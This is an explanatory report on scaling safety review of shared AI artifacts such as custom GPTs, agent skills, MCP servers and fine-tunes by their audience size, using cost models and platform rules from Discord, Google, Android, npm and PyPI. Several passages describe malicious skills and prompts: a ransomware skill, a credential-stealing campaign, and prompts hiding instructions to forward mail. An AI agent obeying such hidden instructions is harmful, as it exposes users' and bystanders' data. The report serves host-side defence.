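# Matching Safety Checks on Shared AI Tools and Models to the Size of Their Audience

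## What is shared, who checks it and how an audience is counted

People can set up AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a particular job and share the result. For example, a teacher writes instructions that turn ChatGPT into a Latin tutor and sends the link to a class. A programmer packages a routine for reading invoices and uploads it to a public marketplace, where thousands of strangers add it to their own assistants. In this report, an *artifact* is anything a user builds on or from an AI system and shares, and a *host* is the store, hub or platform that distributes it and can check, restrict or remove it.

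Some artifacts do harm, through carelessness or by design, and examining every one closely would take a great deal of work. One proposal for limiting that work is *reach-dependent review*, in which an artifact faces heavier checks as its *reach*, the number of people it can affect, grows. A *threshold* is the level of reach at which a further check is required. Whether this is a good rule depends partly on what artifacts can do, what a check involves and which number the host uses to measure reach.

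### The things people share

The simplest artifact is a **prompt**, which is text containing instructions for a model. Since September 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to share the prompt behind a generated image so that others can make their own version, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A prompt has no access to anything by itself. But if someone pastes it into an assistant that can read their mail, the assistant follows its instructions with that access. A long prompt can hide an instruction to forward messages, including those written by people who never saw the prompt.

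A **custom GPT** is a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured for one purpose. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* explains that it can combine instructions, uploaded reference files, tools such as web search, and connections to outside services. For example, a membership association's GPT that answers questions from its rulebook can give a member the wrong deadline. If the association has added an "action", which connects the GPT to an outside server the builder chooses, parts of what the member types may also go to that server. OpenAI does not audit or control what happens to the data there. Builders cannot read other people's conversations with their GPTs, so an action is the obvious way for a dishonest builder to collect what users type. If a member pastes in a colleague's complaint, the colleague's data may be sent too.

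An **agent** carries out a task over several steps and chooses which tools to use. For example, according to OpenAI's *Nota Keluaran*, the Malay edition of its release notes, eligible American online businesses have been able to build an agent that answers customers' questions in ChatGPT since November 10, 2026. Such an agent might misstate a refund policy, but one that can also send email or make payments can harm people who never chose to deal with it.

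A **skill** is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for PDF files. Its header tells the agent to use the skill when PDFs come up. When a user asks about one, the agent loads the rest of the instructions, which tell it to run a bundled script on the file. The script's privileges depend on where it runs. On Anthropic's programming interface, the skill runs in an isolated environment, but in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, it can run with all of the user's privileges unless the user turns on isolation.

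The damage can be serious. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill ran live ransomware. After the user approved it once, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. They also describe a campaign of malicious skills that collected more than 1.7 million installations during July 2026 before anyone disrupted it. The campaign stole login keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens from developers' machines, and credentials like these give access to other people's systems as well as the victim's.

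An **MCP server** offers tools to an assistant through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard introduced in November 2024. A server for a shop's customer database might have one tool that finds a customer and another that changes an address. A mistaken call to the second could send a customer's parcel to the wrong address. Connecting 10 assistants to 50 services one pair at a time could take 500 separate integrations, but with a shared protocol each of the 60 parties needs to support it only once. A server's audience is hard to count because the server works in many assistants and people typically install it straight from its source code repository, so there may be no single host that knows how many users it has.

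A **plugin** packages skills, connections to outside services, or both. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes one that gathers progress updates from Slack, a workplace messaging service, and Linear, a project tracker, and drafts a weekly update. A plugin is limited to the permissions of the accounts it uses, but it can still copy a colleague's private remark into a report for the whole team.

Finally, a **fine-tune** is a model, or a small add-on to one, that someone makes by further training and shares for others to run. An add-on might let an image model produce watercolors. The same technique can let it reproduce a real person's face, and the harm then falls on that person, who is neither the publisher nor a user. People often run fine-tunes on their own computers, so the host can see the download but not how the fine-tune is used afterwards.

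### What a review can consist of

"Review" covers several different activities. One is the *identity check*, which establishes who is behind an artifact. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* explains that a builder who wants to publish to everyone may have to complete a profile, which for a personal account can mean verifying billing details or ownership of a web domain. Businesses that want a customer-service agent in ChatGPT must pass a check by Persona, an identity verification company. Neither check shows what the artifact does, but both help the host later if it wants to find a publisher or keep a banned one out.

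An *automated scan* uses software to search the artifact for forbidden content, known malicious code or suspicious instructions. OpenAI may run one before it lets a builder share a GPT more widely. A builder whose GPT fails can change it and try again, keep it private or, in some cases, appeal. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* states that the builder can't edit or share the GPT during an appeal.

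In a *human test*, a person uses the artifact and tries to make it misbehave. This is slow, and it isn't always about safety. For example, OpenAI gives some plugins a "Verified" badge after reviewing them for quality, reliability and usefulness. It tells organizations that the badge does not replace their own privacy and security review.

A host can also require a *data-access justification*, in which the developer explains why the artifact needs each kind of data it requests. For example, the developer of a scheduling assistant that requests access to a whole mailbox would have to explain why access to the calendar is not enough. OpenAI's rule for public GPTs with actions is weaker because the builder must link to a valid privacy policy, which describes what happens to the data but not why the GPT needs it.

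Any of these becomes a *pre-publication review* when the artifact must pass it before strangers can find or install it. *Monitoring after release* consists of user reports, repeat scans, tracking which servers the artifact contacts, and removing the artifact if a problem is found. It is the only way to catch harm that was absent or well hidden at approval.

### Sharing levels, and the move from GPTs to plugins

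Custom GPTs can be shared in the usual steps from private to public. A GPT can be invite-only, which on a personal account means only its owner can use it. In a workspace, the shared account of a company or school, the owner can open it to named people and groups, any member with the link, or every member. The next step is to open it to anyone with the link, including people outside the workspace, and the widest is to list it in the GPT Store, a public catalog.

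These levels determine who may open a GPT, but the number of people who do can be very different. Direct sharing has a limit of 100 recipients, but OpenAI counts a group as one recipient however many members it has. An owner who shares a GPT with 50 individuals and 50 groups of 200 people has used 100 recipients to reach 10,050 people, if nobody appears twice. Link sharing has no such limit, and a link that the owner posts on a busy forum may reach more people than most listings in the store.

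OpenAI is now dismantling this system, and it has already shut down an earlier one. Its first ChatGPT plugins, launched in 2023, let the model call an outside company's server through a fixed list of operations. Each plugin had to pass automated and human checks before it entered the plugin store. Few developers or users adopted them, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the programming expertise needed to build them. OpenAI shut the plugins down on April 9, 2024 and directed developers to custom GPTs, which need no code. Some developers objected, including one quoted by Gizmodo who thought the plugins "superior".

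Plugins have since returned as a different product under the old name. On July 9, 2026 OpenAI replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory, and on September 11 it announced that custom GPTs would retire. Personal accounts had already lost the power to make new ones by August 18, when a user quoted the rule in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). The end of creation for affected Enterprise workspaces has a dated entry, October 26, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. In early December 2026 the terms differ by account:

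| Account | Can it create new custom GPTs? | When its GPTs retire |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Go, Plus, Pro | No | December 11, 2026 |
| Business, Edu | Depends on product availability, workspace settings and permissions | December 11, 2026 |
| Affected Enterprise workspaces | No, since October 26, 2026 | December 11, 2026, or February 28, 2027 with an approved deferral |
| FedRAMP workspaces (under the US government's cloud security program) | Yes | February 28, 2027 |

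Until then, existing GPTs still work, and owners with the right plan and permissions can edit any they have not migrated. The notice in a workspace may set other dates. Some OpenAI pages gave February 11, 2027 for the exceptions, but the newer text gives February 28. *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a trade guide from Comms With AI whose author checked the dates on December 4, also gives February 28.

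When a custom GPT is converted to a plugin, its audience does not carry over. Instructions, reference files and connected apps transfer, but custom actions and sharing settings do not, and the new plugin starts private, according to Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026). OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that people who can use a public GPT may have no access to its replacement. A GPT with 100,000 users can therefore become a plugin that only its owner can use. The owner may then be able to share it with invited people, with workspace members who have the link, or through the workspace's own directory. OpenAI's list of sharing options does not include a link that works outside the workspace. Publishing in the public directory is a separate step that requires OpenAI's review.

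Google is also replacing Gems, its counterpart to custom GPTs, with skills, which it builds on the same file format that Li and colleagues analyze. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills* that Gems became read-only on personal accounts on November 17, 2026 and disappear on December 17. Business customers keep theirs until at least March 2027 and schools until at least June.

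### Five ways to count an audience

A threshold needs a number, and hosts have several to choose from.

*Installs* count the accounts or machines to which someone has added the artifact. The administrator of a ChatGPT workspace can set a plugin to install automatically for every eligible member, so one decision may add thousands of installs. *Downloads* count the copies that people or machines fetch. Automated systems that rebuild software many times a day may fetch a new copy each time, while copies passed from one person to another aren't counted. *Active users* are the distinct people who used the artifact in some period, often a month. This is closer to what most people mean by an audience, but the host can't observe the use of a fine-tune on someone's laptop. *People who can see it* are the potential audience, which for a public listing is everyone who visits the host. *Stars* are public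 bookmarks, which people can give without running the artifact.

Three invented skills serve as examples here. A company writes the first for expense claims, and its administrator installs it for all 20,000 employees. The second extracts tables from PDFs and sits on a public hub with a million visitors, where automated systems fetch it day and night. The third, on the same hub, writes pitches for startups and has just gone viral on social media.

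| Measure | Expense claims | PDF tables | Startup pitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs | 20,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Downloads | 0 | 90,000 | 6,000 |
| Monthly active users | 600 | 2,500 | 300 |
| People who can see it | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stars | 0 | 400 | 9,000 |

The PDF skill ranks last by installs, first by downloads and active users, and second by stars. If the host sets its threshold at 10,000, only the expense skill faces a further check when the host counts installs, and only the PDF skill does when it counts downloads. All three skills face a further check if the host counts potential viewers, and none do if it counts active users or stars.

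Hosts sometimes change which measure they use. In August 2026 OpenAI began to rank plugins on web and mobile by whether people keep using them after installation. This ranking determines what users see first and does not affect review. The chat platform Discord has changed the measure it bases its app requirements on. All five measures leave out third parties. For example, a skill whose only user works in a hospital's billing office may touch the records of every patient.

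There are four views on how much weight audience numbers should have. The first is that checks should become heavier as reach grows. The second is that everything public should be reviewed before strangers can get it. The third is that the check should depend on *capability*, meaning what the artifact can do when it runs, such as read files or send data out, regardless of audience size. The fourth is that people should be able to publish freely, with hosts removing harmful artifacts once the harm appears. Much of the disagreement is about whether an artifact can spread too fast for checks that start only once it has an audience, whether an approval still holds after the artifact changes, and which observable facts about an artifact predict harm.

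## The argument for checking widely used artifacts more heavily

Reviewing an artifact takes a host about the same work whether ten people use it or ten million, because the reviewer reads the same instructions and runs the same scripts. But the harm a review can prevent grows with the audience, because a skill that deletes files can delete them on every machine where someone installs it. An hour of review therefore prevents more harm when the host spends it on a widely used artifact, and for a small enough audience, the harm it would prevent is too small to justify the review.

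Both premises are familiar from social media. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) draws on an estimate that platform moderators review 600 to 800 items a day, or roughly 75 to 100 an hour. A long video takes longer to review than a short text, but the number of viewers doesn't affect the time a video takes. In *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?*, Schultz (2018), then Facebook's vice president of analytics, defined the total impact of violating content as its views multiplied by the impact of each view. He considered a hateful post with a million views in 10 minutes far worse than one with 10 views in 30 minutes.

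### The break-even audience

Suppose a host is deciding whether to review one artifact that n people will use. Call q the chance that the artifact is harmful, h the chance that a harmful one hurts any given user, and L the loss to each user it hurts. With no review, the expected loss is n × q × h × L. If a review catches a harmful artifact with probability s, and the host removes it before it hurts anyone, the review prevents an average loss of n × q × h × L × s. That is worth doing when the amount exceeds C, the cost of the review. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the break-even audience:

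n* = C / (q × h × L × s)

Suppose a review costs $500 in staff time and catches 60% of harmful artifacts. The host estimates that 5% of artifacts like this one are harmful, that a harmful one hurts 2% of its users, and that each of those users loses $200. The review then prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.02 × $200 × 0.6, or 12 cents, per user, so it covers its cost if the artifact has about 4,200 users.

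If the artifact can make payments and each injured user loses $20,000, the break-even audience falls to about 42. If an automated scan at $0.05 catches as much as the $500 review, the break-even audience falls to 0.4, so the scan is worthwhile even for an artifact with a single user. An audience threshold is therefore needed only for expensive checks, since cheap ones are worth running on every artifact.

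Multiplying the loss per user by 100 changes the decision as much as multiplying the audience by 100, so even a host that accepts this argument should begin heavier checks at a smaller audience for artifacts that can spend money or read credentials.

The n in the formula is the audience still to come, which may be much smaller than the total. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined more than 2 million Facebook posts from American news sources. The posts that Facebook removed had been up for a median of 21 hours. Most of their audience had already seen them by then, so the removals prevented at most 21.3% of the predicted engagement. Software is a little different because people keep running what they have installed, so a late removal can still protect them if the host can disable installed copies.

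Manufacturers have a similar rule for incoming parts. The statistician W. Edwards Deming showed that, under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none (SPC for Excel, *Inspecting Supplier Material*, 2005). Inspecting every part is cheaper when the share of defective parts is larger than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. Reach-dependent review applies the same test, except that the harm from letting a bad artifact through grows with its audience.

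But attackers, unlike parts, can respond to the inspection policy. In the ClawHavoc campaign, which researchers uncovered in February 2026, attackers put hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, a public hub for the OpenClaw agent. An attacker with 200 skills at 2,000 users each would reach up to 400,000 people while keeping every skill well below the 4,200-user threshold. A host that uses a threshold therefore has to count the combined audience of a publisher's artifacts, and of near-copies from different accounts.

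### The formula with real prices and base rates

The 5% in the example is far higher than the shares of malicious skills researchers have found on public skill hubs. Liu and colleagues, in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. At that rate, the $500 review breaks even at an audience of about 130,000. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills. A manual check confirmed 400 of those flagged, or 0.27% of the collection. At that rate, the break-even audience is about 78,000.

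Neither figure is a firm estimate of q. Both leave out malicious skills that the researchers' tools missed and skills that do damage through carelessness. On the other hand, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, rechecked the 157 skills and found clear malicious intent in only 95. Using 95 raises the break-even audience to about 216,000. A host that picks one threshold would be wrong to treat it as precise.

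The conclusion about cheap checks has much stronger support. Yang and colleagues ran six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Scans that used a language model cost between $0.0004 and $0.55 per skill. The most accurate setup, a detector called skill-vetter running on the open-weight model Qwen3.6, cost about a tenth of a cent per skill and caught 93% of the malicious skills. The table uses the example's h of 2% throughout.

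| Check | C | q | L | s | Break-even audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented human review | $500 | 5% | $200 | 60% | 4,200 |
| Same review, larger loss | $500 | 5% | $20,000 | 60% | 42 |
| Invented automated scan | $0.05 | 5% | $200 | 60% | Under 1 |
| Human review at the 0.16% base rate | $500 | 0.16% | $200 | 60% | 130,000 |
| Most expensive scan tested | $0.55 | 0.16% | $200 | 86% | 100 |
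| Most accurate scan tested | $0.0012 | 0.16% | $200 | 93% | Under 1 |

The catch rates come from test collections whose malicious skills were mostly synthetic, and detectors tended to do worse on skills from real hubs. If skill-vetter caught only a fifth as many malicious skills as it did in the test, it would still break even at about one user.

### The cost of blocking harmless work

So far the only cost of a check has been the price of running it. Checks also block harmless artifacts. Let w be the chance that this happens to a harmless artifact, F the fixed cost to the builder and the host of sorting out the mistake, and b what each user loses by going without the tool. The check then pays only when

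n × q × h × L × s > C + (1 − q) × w × (F + n × b)

If the reviewer in the invented example blocks 2% of harmless artifacts, and each mistaken block costs $300 to sort out plus $1 per user, the break-even audience rises from about 4,200 to about 5,000.

That is a modest change, but the n × b term can do more damage because it also grows with the audience. When harmful artifacts are rare and the check is inaccurate, each extra user adds more harm from mistakes than benefit, so no audience is large enough to justify blocking on the check's result alone. Skill-vetter on Qwen3.6 wrongly blocked 6.3% of benign skills. At the 0.16% base rate, and with the example's figures for h and L, blocking everything it flags does more harm than good once a harmless skill is worth more than about 9 cents to each user. No hub in the study uses skill-vetter, and the detector with the best overall score among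 those that hubs do use wrongly blocked 17.8% of benign skills.

A host can avoid this problem by sending flagged artifacts to a person instead of blocking them. At the 0.16% base rate, about 2.3% of the skills that skill-vetter flags would be malicious, roughly 14 times the share among all skills. For flagged skills, the break-even audience for the $500 review drops from about 130,000 to about 9,000, if the human reviewer still catches 60% of the malicious ones. The host can then scan every artifact and apply the audience threshold only to the human review.

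*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) includes both kinds of error in its model of a platform with limited human reviewers. Without a review, the platform can leave a post up and risk the harm, or remove it and risk losing something harmless. It picks whichever has the smaller expected loss, and a review can save that loss. Review does little for a post that is almost certainly harmful, since the platform can simply remove it. It helps most when the platform is unsure and a mistake in either direction would cause a large loss.

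Cheap automated review lets hosts check much more, which makes wrongful blocking more important. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI already did half of the content review at Meta, Facebook's parent company. A month later Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, described users who lost accounts by mistake and could often appeal only through more AI. In November, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relayed complaints from Meta employees that the systems remove posts they shouldn't. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be accurate, because a lower error rate spread over many more decisions can still produce more mistakes. An appeal that goes to another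 automated system may leave those mistakes uncorrected, which raises F.

### Ordering a review queue by expected views

A threshold determines which artifacts need a review, but reviewers may not get to everything that qualifies. Lykouris and Weng cite figures from the second quarter of 2023 of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is 4 million posts a month per reviewer, while a reviewer who handles 100 an hour for 160 hours gets through 16,000. Automated systems settle most cases, and the platform has to decide which of the rest human reviewers should see first.

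Facebook used to review reported posts in chronological order. Its *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a newer system that ranks them by virality, severity of harm and likelihood of violation. Meta listed the same three factors in November 2024 and added that reviewers under the earlier system often spent too much time on minor or plainly unfounded reports.

These factors correspond closely to the terms of the break-even formula, with likelihood matching q, severity matching h × L and virality matching n. Multiplying them gives the expected harm of leaving an item alone. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes Facebook's simulator for its review system, also accounts for the reviewer's time. It defines the "review value" of an item as the bad experiences that a review prevents relative to the time it takes. For example, suppose one post has a 50% chance of breaking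 the rules, 1,000 expected views and a review time of one minute. Another has a 5% chance, 100,000 expected views and a review time of five minutes. If the violations would be equally severe, reviewing the first post prevents 500 expected harmful views per minute and reviewing the second prevents 1,000, so the second has priority even though it probably doesn't break the rules.

TikTok and Snap use expected audience differently when reviewing videos. In *Evolving our approach to content enforcement* (Keenan, 2023), TikTok's head of trust and safety explained that the company routes videos partly by severity and partly by expected reach, which it judges from the account's following. TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation* adds that videos with many views may also go to human moderators. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, runs an automated check on every video submitted to its Spotlight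 feed, and human moderators review a video before Snap can recommend it to a large audience. Of these, Snap's process is the closest to reach-dependent review. It also puts the expensive human review before a video reaches a large audience, which avoids some of the problems with artifacts that spread while they await review.

Ranking by expected views requires forecasting popularity, and such forecasts are often wrong. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) gives a method for updating the forecast throughout an item's life, with moderation queues as one application. But *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show that even a good forecast can lead a host to review the wrong items.

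Suppose a host receives one text and one video in each period and has time to review only one item per period. An unreviewed text does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, or 10 in all. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period. It then has an even chance of doing no more harm or of going viral and doing 6 units in each of the next four periods, so its expected harm is 15. If the host ranks items by expected harm, it always reviews the new video, and the unreviewed texts do 10 units of harm per period. If it instead lets each video run for one period and reviews it only if it goes viral, it can review the new text in the half of periods when no video has gone viral. The average harm is then 8 units per period, 3 from the video and 5 from the text.

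Their practical version of this idea multiplies the chance of a violation by the sum of the views in the latest period and the predicted remaining views, with a cap on the prediction. The cap stops a small chance of enormous popularity from dominating the queue. They simulated it on the real view histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, with enough reviewers to check 1% to 20% of the queue. It cut violating views by at least 3.6% compared with two audience-based rules, one that Meta has deployed and one from the simulator work of Makhijani and colleagues. It also needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours to get the same result. The violation probabilities were random and unrelated to a video's popularity, so the simulation can't show how well the rule works if harmful items spread differently from harmless ones.

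A platform that hosts AI artifacts therefore doesn't need to spend $500 checking everything that might become widely used. It can wait to see what does, as long as little harm happens in the meantime. Waiting may be acceptable for a skill that gives mediocre tax advice, but a skill that steals credentials on its first run does its full damage to early users while the platform waits.

### When harm does not grow with the number of users

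The formula treats the 10,000th user as adding the same expected harm as the first, which is doubtful because large audiences notice problems. Suppose that each injured user in the invented example has a 1% chance of reporting the artifact, and that the host removes it at the first report. On average, 100 people are hurt before removal, at a cost of $20,000, and the total hardly grows for audiences well above 5,000. A review then prevents at most about $600 of harm on average, barely more than its cost. At the 0.16% base rate, it prevents about $19 and never recovers its cost. But harm is limited in this way only if victims notice and report it, and they often see no sign of data theft. Among the 400 malicious skills that *MalSkills* confirmed, data theft was by far the most common behavior.

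More seriously, the formula counts only harm to the people who run the artifact. It omits harm to outsiders, who never chose the artifact and may not know it exists. Schultz gave an example from Facebook, where a man posts a naked image of a woman who broke up with him. Facebook would move that image up its removal queue because of the harm to the woman, who is injured even if few people see it. Similarly, one user of a fine-tune that makes sexual deepfakes of a real person can produce the images and send them to everyone the victim knows.

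Outsiders can be added to the formula. Let a be the chance that a given user turns a harmful artifact on other people, v the number of people whom such a user injures, and D the loss to each of them:

n* = C / (q × s × (h × L + a × v × D))

A hypothetical agent writes convincing messages that appear to come from a bank. If one user in 1,000 uses it for fraud and defrauds 500 people of $400 each, the average loss to outsiders is $200 per user. Adding this to the $4 average loss to users themselves from the earlier example lowers the break-even audience from about 4,200 to about 82.

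Even that probably overstates the case for the threshold, because a is unlikely to stay the same as the audience changes. A general writing assistant with a million users has a few fraudsters among them, while a tool that 40 people share for fraud may have only fraudsters as users. With the same figures for victims and losses, those 40 people would take $8 million, and a threshold based on audience would never select their tool for review. Money is also a poor measure of the harm a deepfake does to someone. Schultz accepted that Facebook could not compare different harms numerically and described sorting them into categories by priority instead. A host could do the same and require the heavier check for some categories at any audience size.

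Other harms grow faster than the audience, or do not exist until it is large. Suppose a skill for screening job applications wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants who have a gap in their employment history. If only one employer uses it, those applicants can find work elsewhere. If ten employers used different skills with the same error rate and independent errors, a given applicant would have about a 6 in a million chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same skill and it judges the applicant the same way every time, that chance is 30%. Correlated failures can also increase each person's loss. One person loses some money if their trading agent misreads a news report, but if 50,000 people's agents misread it at the same moment, their trades can push the price down and make the loss larger for all of them.

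This is the best reason to make checks depend on reach, since checks based on capability would miss an ordinary screening skill, however cautious they were. It also means a heavier check can't just be a longer version of the first one. A reviewer who runs a single copy of the trading agent will not see what happens when thousands of copies act together, so s is close to zero however many hours of review the host pays for. The host would have to simulate many copies at once, or watch what they do together after release.

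## Platforms that add requirements as an app gains users

Discord and Google require some developers to pass a further check when their apps reach a certain number of people. In 2022, two large registries of open-source code introduced similar rules for their most popular packages. A host can use the break-even formula to decide when a check is worth its cost, but it must also decide what to count and what an app may do while the check is pending. These platforms have made very different choices on both. Most of their checks establish who the developer is or why an app needs certain data, and only Google's security assessment tests the software itself.

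### Discord's move from 100 servers to 10,000 users

Discord is a chat platform where people gather in communities called servers. A server's administrators can add apps, often called bots, which developers write to welcome newcomers, run games or remove spam. The risk is similar to that of a shared skill, because a stranger's software gets access to people's conversations.

In 2020 Discord announced that bots would need verification to grow past 100 servers. Developers could apply once their bot was in 76 servers. A person read each application. During a transition period that ended on October 7, 2020, Discord aimed to reply within five business days. After that date, an unverified bot already in 100 servers could not join another.

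As part of the same process, developers had to justify their bots' use of certain kinds of data. Discord calls the permissions for this data *privileged intents* and lists three. One lets a bot see whether users are online and what they are doing, another lets it see a server's members and who joins or leaves, and the third lets it read the content of messages.

The block on growth could affect people who had no part in the application. In *Discord integration* (2026), a thread on the forum of the customer service software company Intercom, a customer reported in May that Intercom's bot could not join their server because Discord had not yet verified it. Intercom's support staff had no date for a fix.

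On June 10, 2026, Discord replaced its rule for privileged intents with the procedure described in *A Note to App Developers*. While an app has access to fewer than 10,000 unique users, its developer can switch the intents on without approval. When it reaches 10,000, Discord notifies the owner, who has 90 days to apply. If the owner applies in time, the app keeps the data the intents provide and can continue joining servers during the review. Otherwise, Discord cuts off that data, but the rest of the app still works and the owner can apply later. Developers must also reapply every year.

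Discord's *Updated Requirements to How Apps Access Data in Servers* says one reason for the change was that an app in one enormous community could read its members' data without a review, because it was in only one server. Suppose one bot is in 50 servers with 1,000 members each, and another is in 200 servers with 30 members each. The first can reach up to 50,000 people and the second at most 6,000, but the old rule counted servers, so it required a review only for the second. The new rule requires one only for the first, unless its servers share nearly all their members.

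Of the five ways to count an audience, this count is closest to the number of people who can see the artifact. It suits this risk because a bot that reads messages also reads those of members who never use it, so the count is close to the number of people whose data the bot can collect. It would be a poor guide to how many people use the bot. Developers cannot look up their own count, so they learn that they have crossed the threshold only when Discord tells them.

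In the review, the developer must justify the app's access to data by explaining what the app does with each kind, why it could not work without it, and how long it keeps anything it stores. Discord gives "My bot needs message content" as an example of an inadequate answer. A better one explains that the bot scans messages for phishing links. Developers can add screenshots or video. The review can stop an app from holding data it doesn't need, but it is much weaker against a dishonest developer, who could build a real phishing filter and also keep a copy of every message. If Discord refuses an application, it may remove the app's access at once or give the developer time to correct the problem while the app keeps its access.

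Discord moved only the data review to a user count. According to its *Getting Your App Verified*, an app still needs verification to grow past 100 servers, and the owner must prove their identity through Stripe, a payments company. An app in 150 small servers with 6,000 users therefore needs an identity check but no data review, while an app that reads messages in a single server of 300,000 people needs the data review but no identity check.

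### Google's cap of 100 users

When an app asks to read someone's Gmail, Google shows the person what the app wants and lets them accept or refuse. Google classes the riskier permissions as "sensitive" or "restricted". An app can request these before Google approves them, but users see a warning that Google has not verified the app, and only 100 people can grant the permissions. According to Google's *Manage App Audience*, this cap applies for the life of the project and developers cannot reset it. Google may set a different limit for an app because of its history, the developer's reputation or the risk involved. The rule covers any outside app that requests this data, so it would also cover an MCP server that reads its users' Gmail.

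To go past 100 users, the developer has to apply for verification. For restricted permissions, according to Google's *Restricted scope verification*, the developer must explain why narrower access would not be enough and provide a video that shows how a user grants access and what the app then does with the data. If the app can access the data through a server, the developer also needs a security assessment from a Google-approved outside firm at least every 12 months. The process can take several weeks, and the cap stays in place until Google approves the app.

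Google's *Security Assessment* says that an app's assessment tier depends on its number of users, its permissions and other features. An app can move to a higher tier from one year to the next, and once an assessor has validated it at tier 3, it stays there. Tiers match review to audience size more closely than a single threshold does, because the same kind of check becomes more demanding as the audience grows. But Google's description gives no user numbers for the tiers, so developers can't tell from it when growth will bring a harder assessment.

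The cost of an assessment can matter more to a small developer than the cap. Temple (2026), who develops two utility apps, reported in *CASA Assessment* that Google wanted a tier 2 assessment for each, at an expected cost of at least $675 per app. At $675, that is $6.75 per user for an app with 100 users and about 7 cents per user for one with 10,000. Temple expected to recover the money by charging users.

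Another developer replied that an app can often use a "sensitive" permission instead of a "restricted" one. An expensive check can therefore reduce risk before anyone performs it, because it gives developers a reason to request less data. Discord similarly recommends that bots respond to slash commands, which users address to the bot directly, so that the bot doesn't need to read everyone's messages. The break-even formula omits this benefit because it counts only the harmful artifacts that a review catches.

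Google also exempts apps that only members of the organization that owns them can use, however many members there are. If the expense-claims skill from the earlier example were an internal app, its 20,000 installs would not trigger Google's verification, though the company's own administrator might still have to approve it. Administrators can also install an unverified app from Google's Workspace Marketplace for their whole organization, after Google tells them that it is unverified. In both cases Google relies on the administrator's judgment, which is risky unless the administrator looks closely at the app.

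### Android's limited accounts

On Android, Google's threshold determines when developers must prove their identity. Google's *Android developer verification* describes a system in which developers verify their identity and register each app, proving ownership by supplying a copy signed with their private key. Google wants to be able to link a harmful app to a person and make it harder for that person to return under another name.

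Students and hobbyists can instead open a limited distribution account, which requires no fee or government ID. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) announced in June 2026 that these accounts could share apps with up to 20 devices. The accounts became available worldwide in August, and by November Google had raised the limit to 50 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Each recipient has to accept an invitation from the developer, and a developer who wants a larger audience must verify their identity. The cap does little to prevent harms that need only one device, such as spyware that someone installs on a partner's phone.

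Enforcement began on September 30, 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but only for apps installed through seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Google plans to extend it to all countries from January 2027, first for the same seven stores and then, over several months, for every other source of apps. By November, registered apps accounted for more than 99% of Android installs worldwide.

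So far the rule has mostly applied where compliance was already high. More than 99% of apps from Google Play developers were registered by June, according to Forsythe. The developers most likely to object are those who distribute apps from their own websites or through open-source catalogs, and the rule does not yet apply to most of them.

People can still install an unregistered app, though it takes longer. Keverenge (2026) describes the steps in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. The user turns on an option in the phone's developer settings, confirms their identity, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. Google added the delay to disrupt scams in which someone pressures a victim into installing a malicious app. Developers who install apps from a computer with Android's debugging tool don't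 have to wait.

### Stronger logins for popular code packages

Programmers often download packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. Someone who takes over the account behind a popular package can send malicious code to everyone who installs the next version. In 2022 both registries began to require two-factor authentication from the people who maintain their most popular packages. These maintainers need a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a hardware key.

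GitHub, which runs npm, introduced the rule in stages. *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) describes the first stage, which began in February with the 100 packages that had the most *dependents*, meaning other packages that rely on them. Maintainers without two-factor login had to set it up before they could change their email address or add another maintainer. *Top-500 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) announced an extension of the rule in May. In November, *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) announced its extension to every package with more than 1 million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents, with 15 days' notice.

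Counting the packages that depend on a given package can reveal users that a count of direct installs misses. Few people might install a small date-formatting package directly, while millions use it through other packages that include it. Hosts of AI skills could use a similar measure if skills start to depend on one another.

PyPI labeled a project "critical" if it was in the top 1% by downloads over the previous six months, and gave the same label to the packages that PyPI itself depends on. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a project kept the label even if its downloads later fell. PyPI also gave away 4,000 hardware keys to help maintainers comply.

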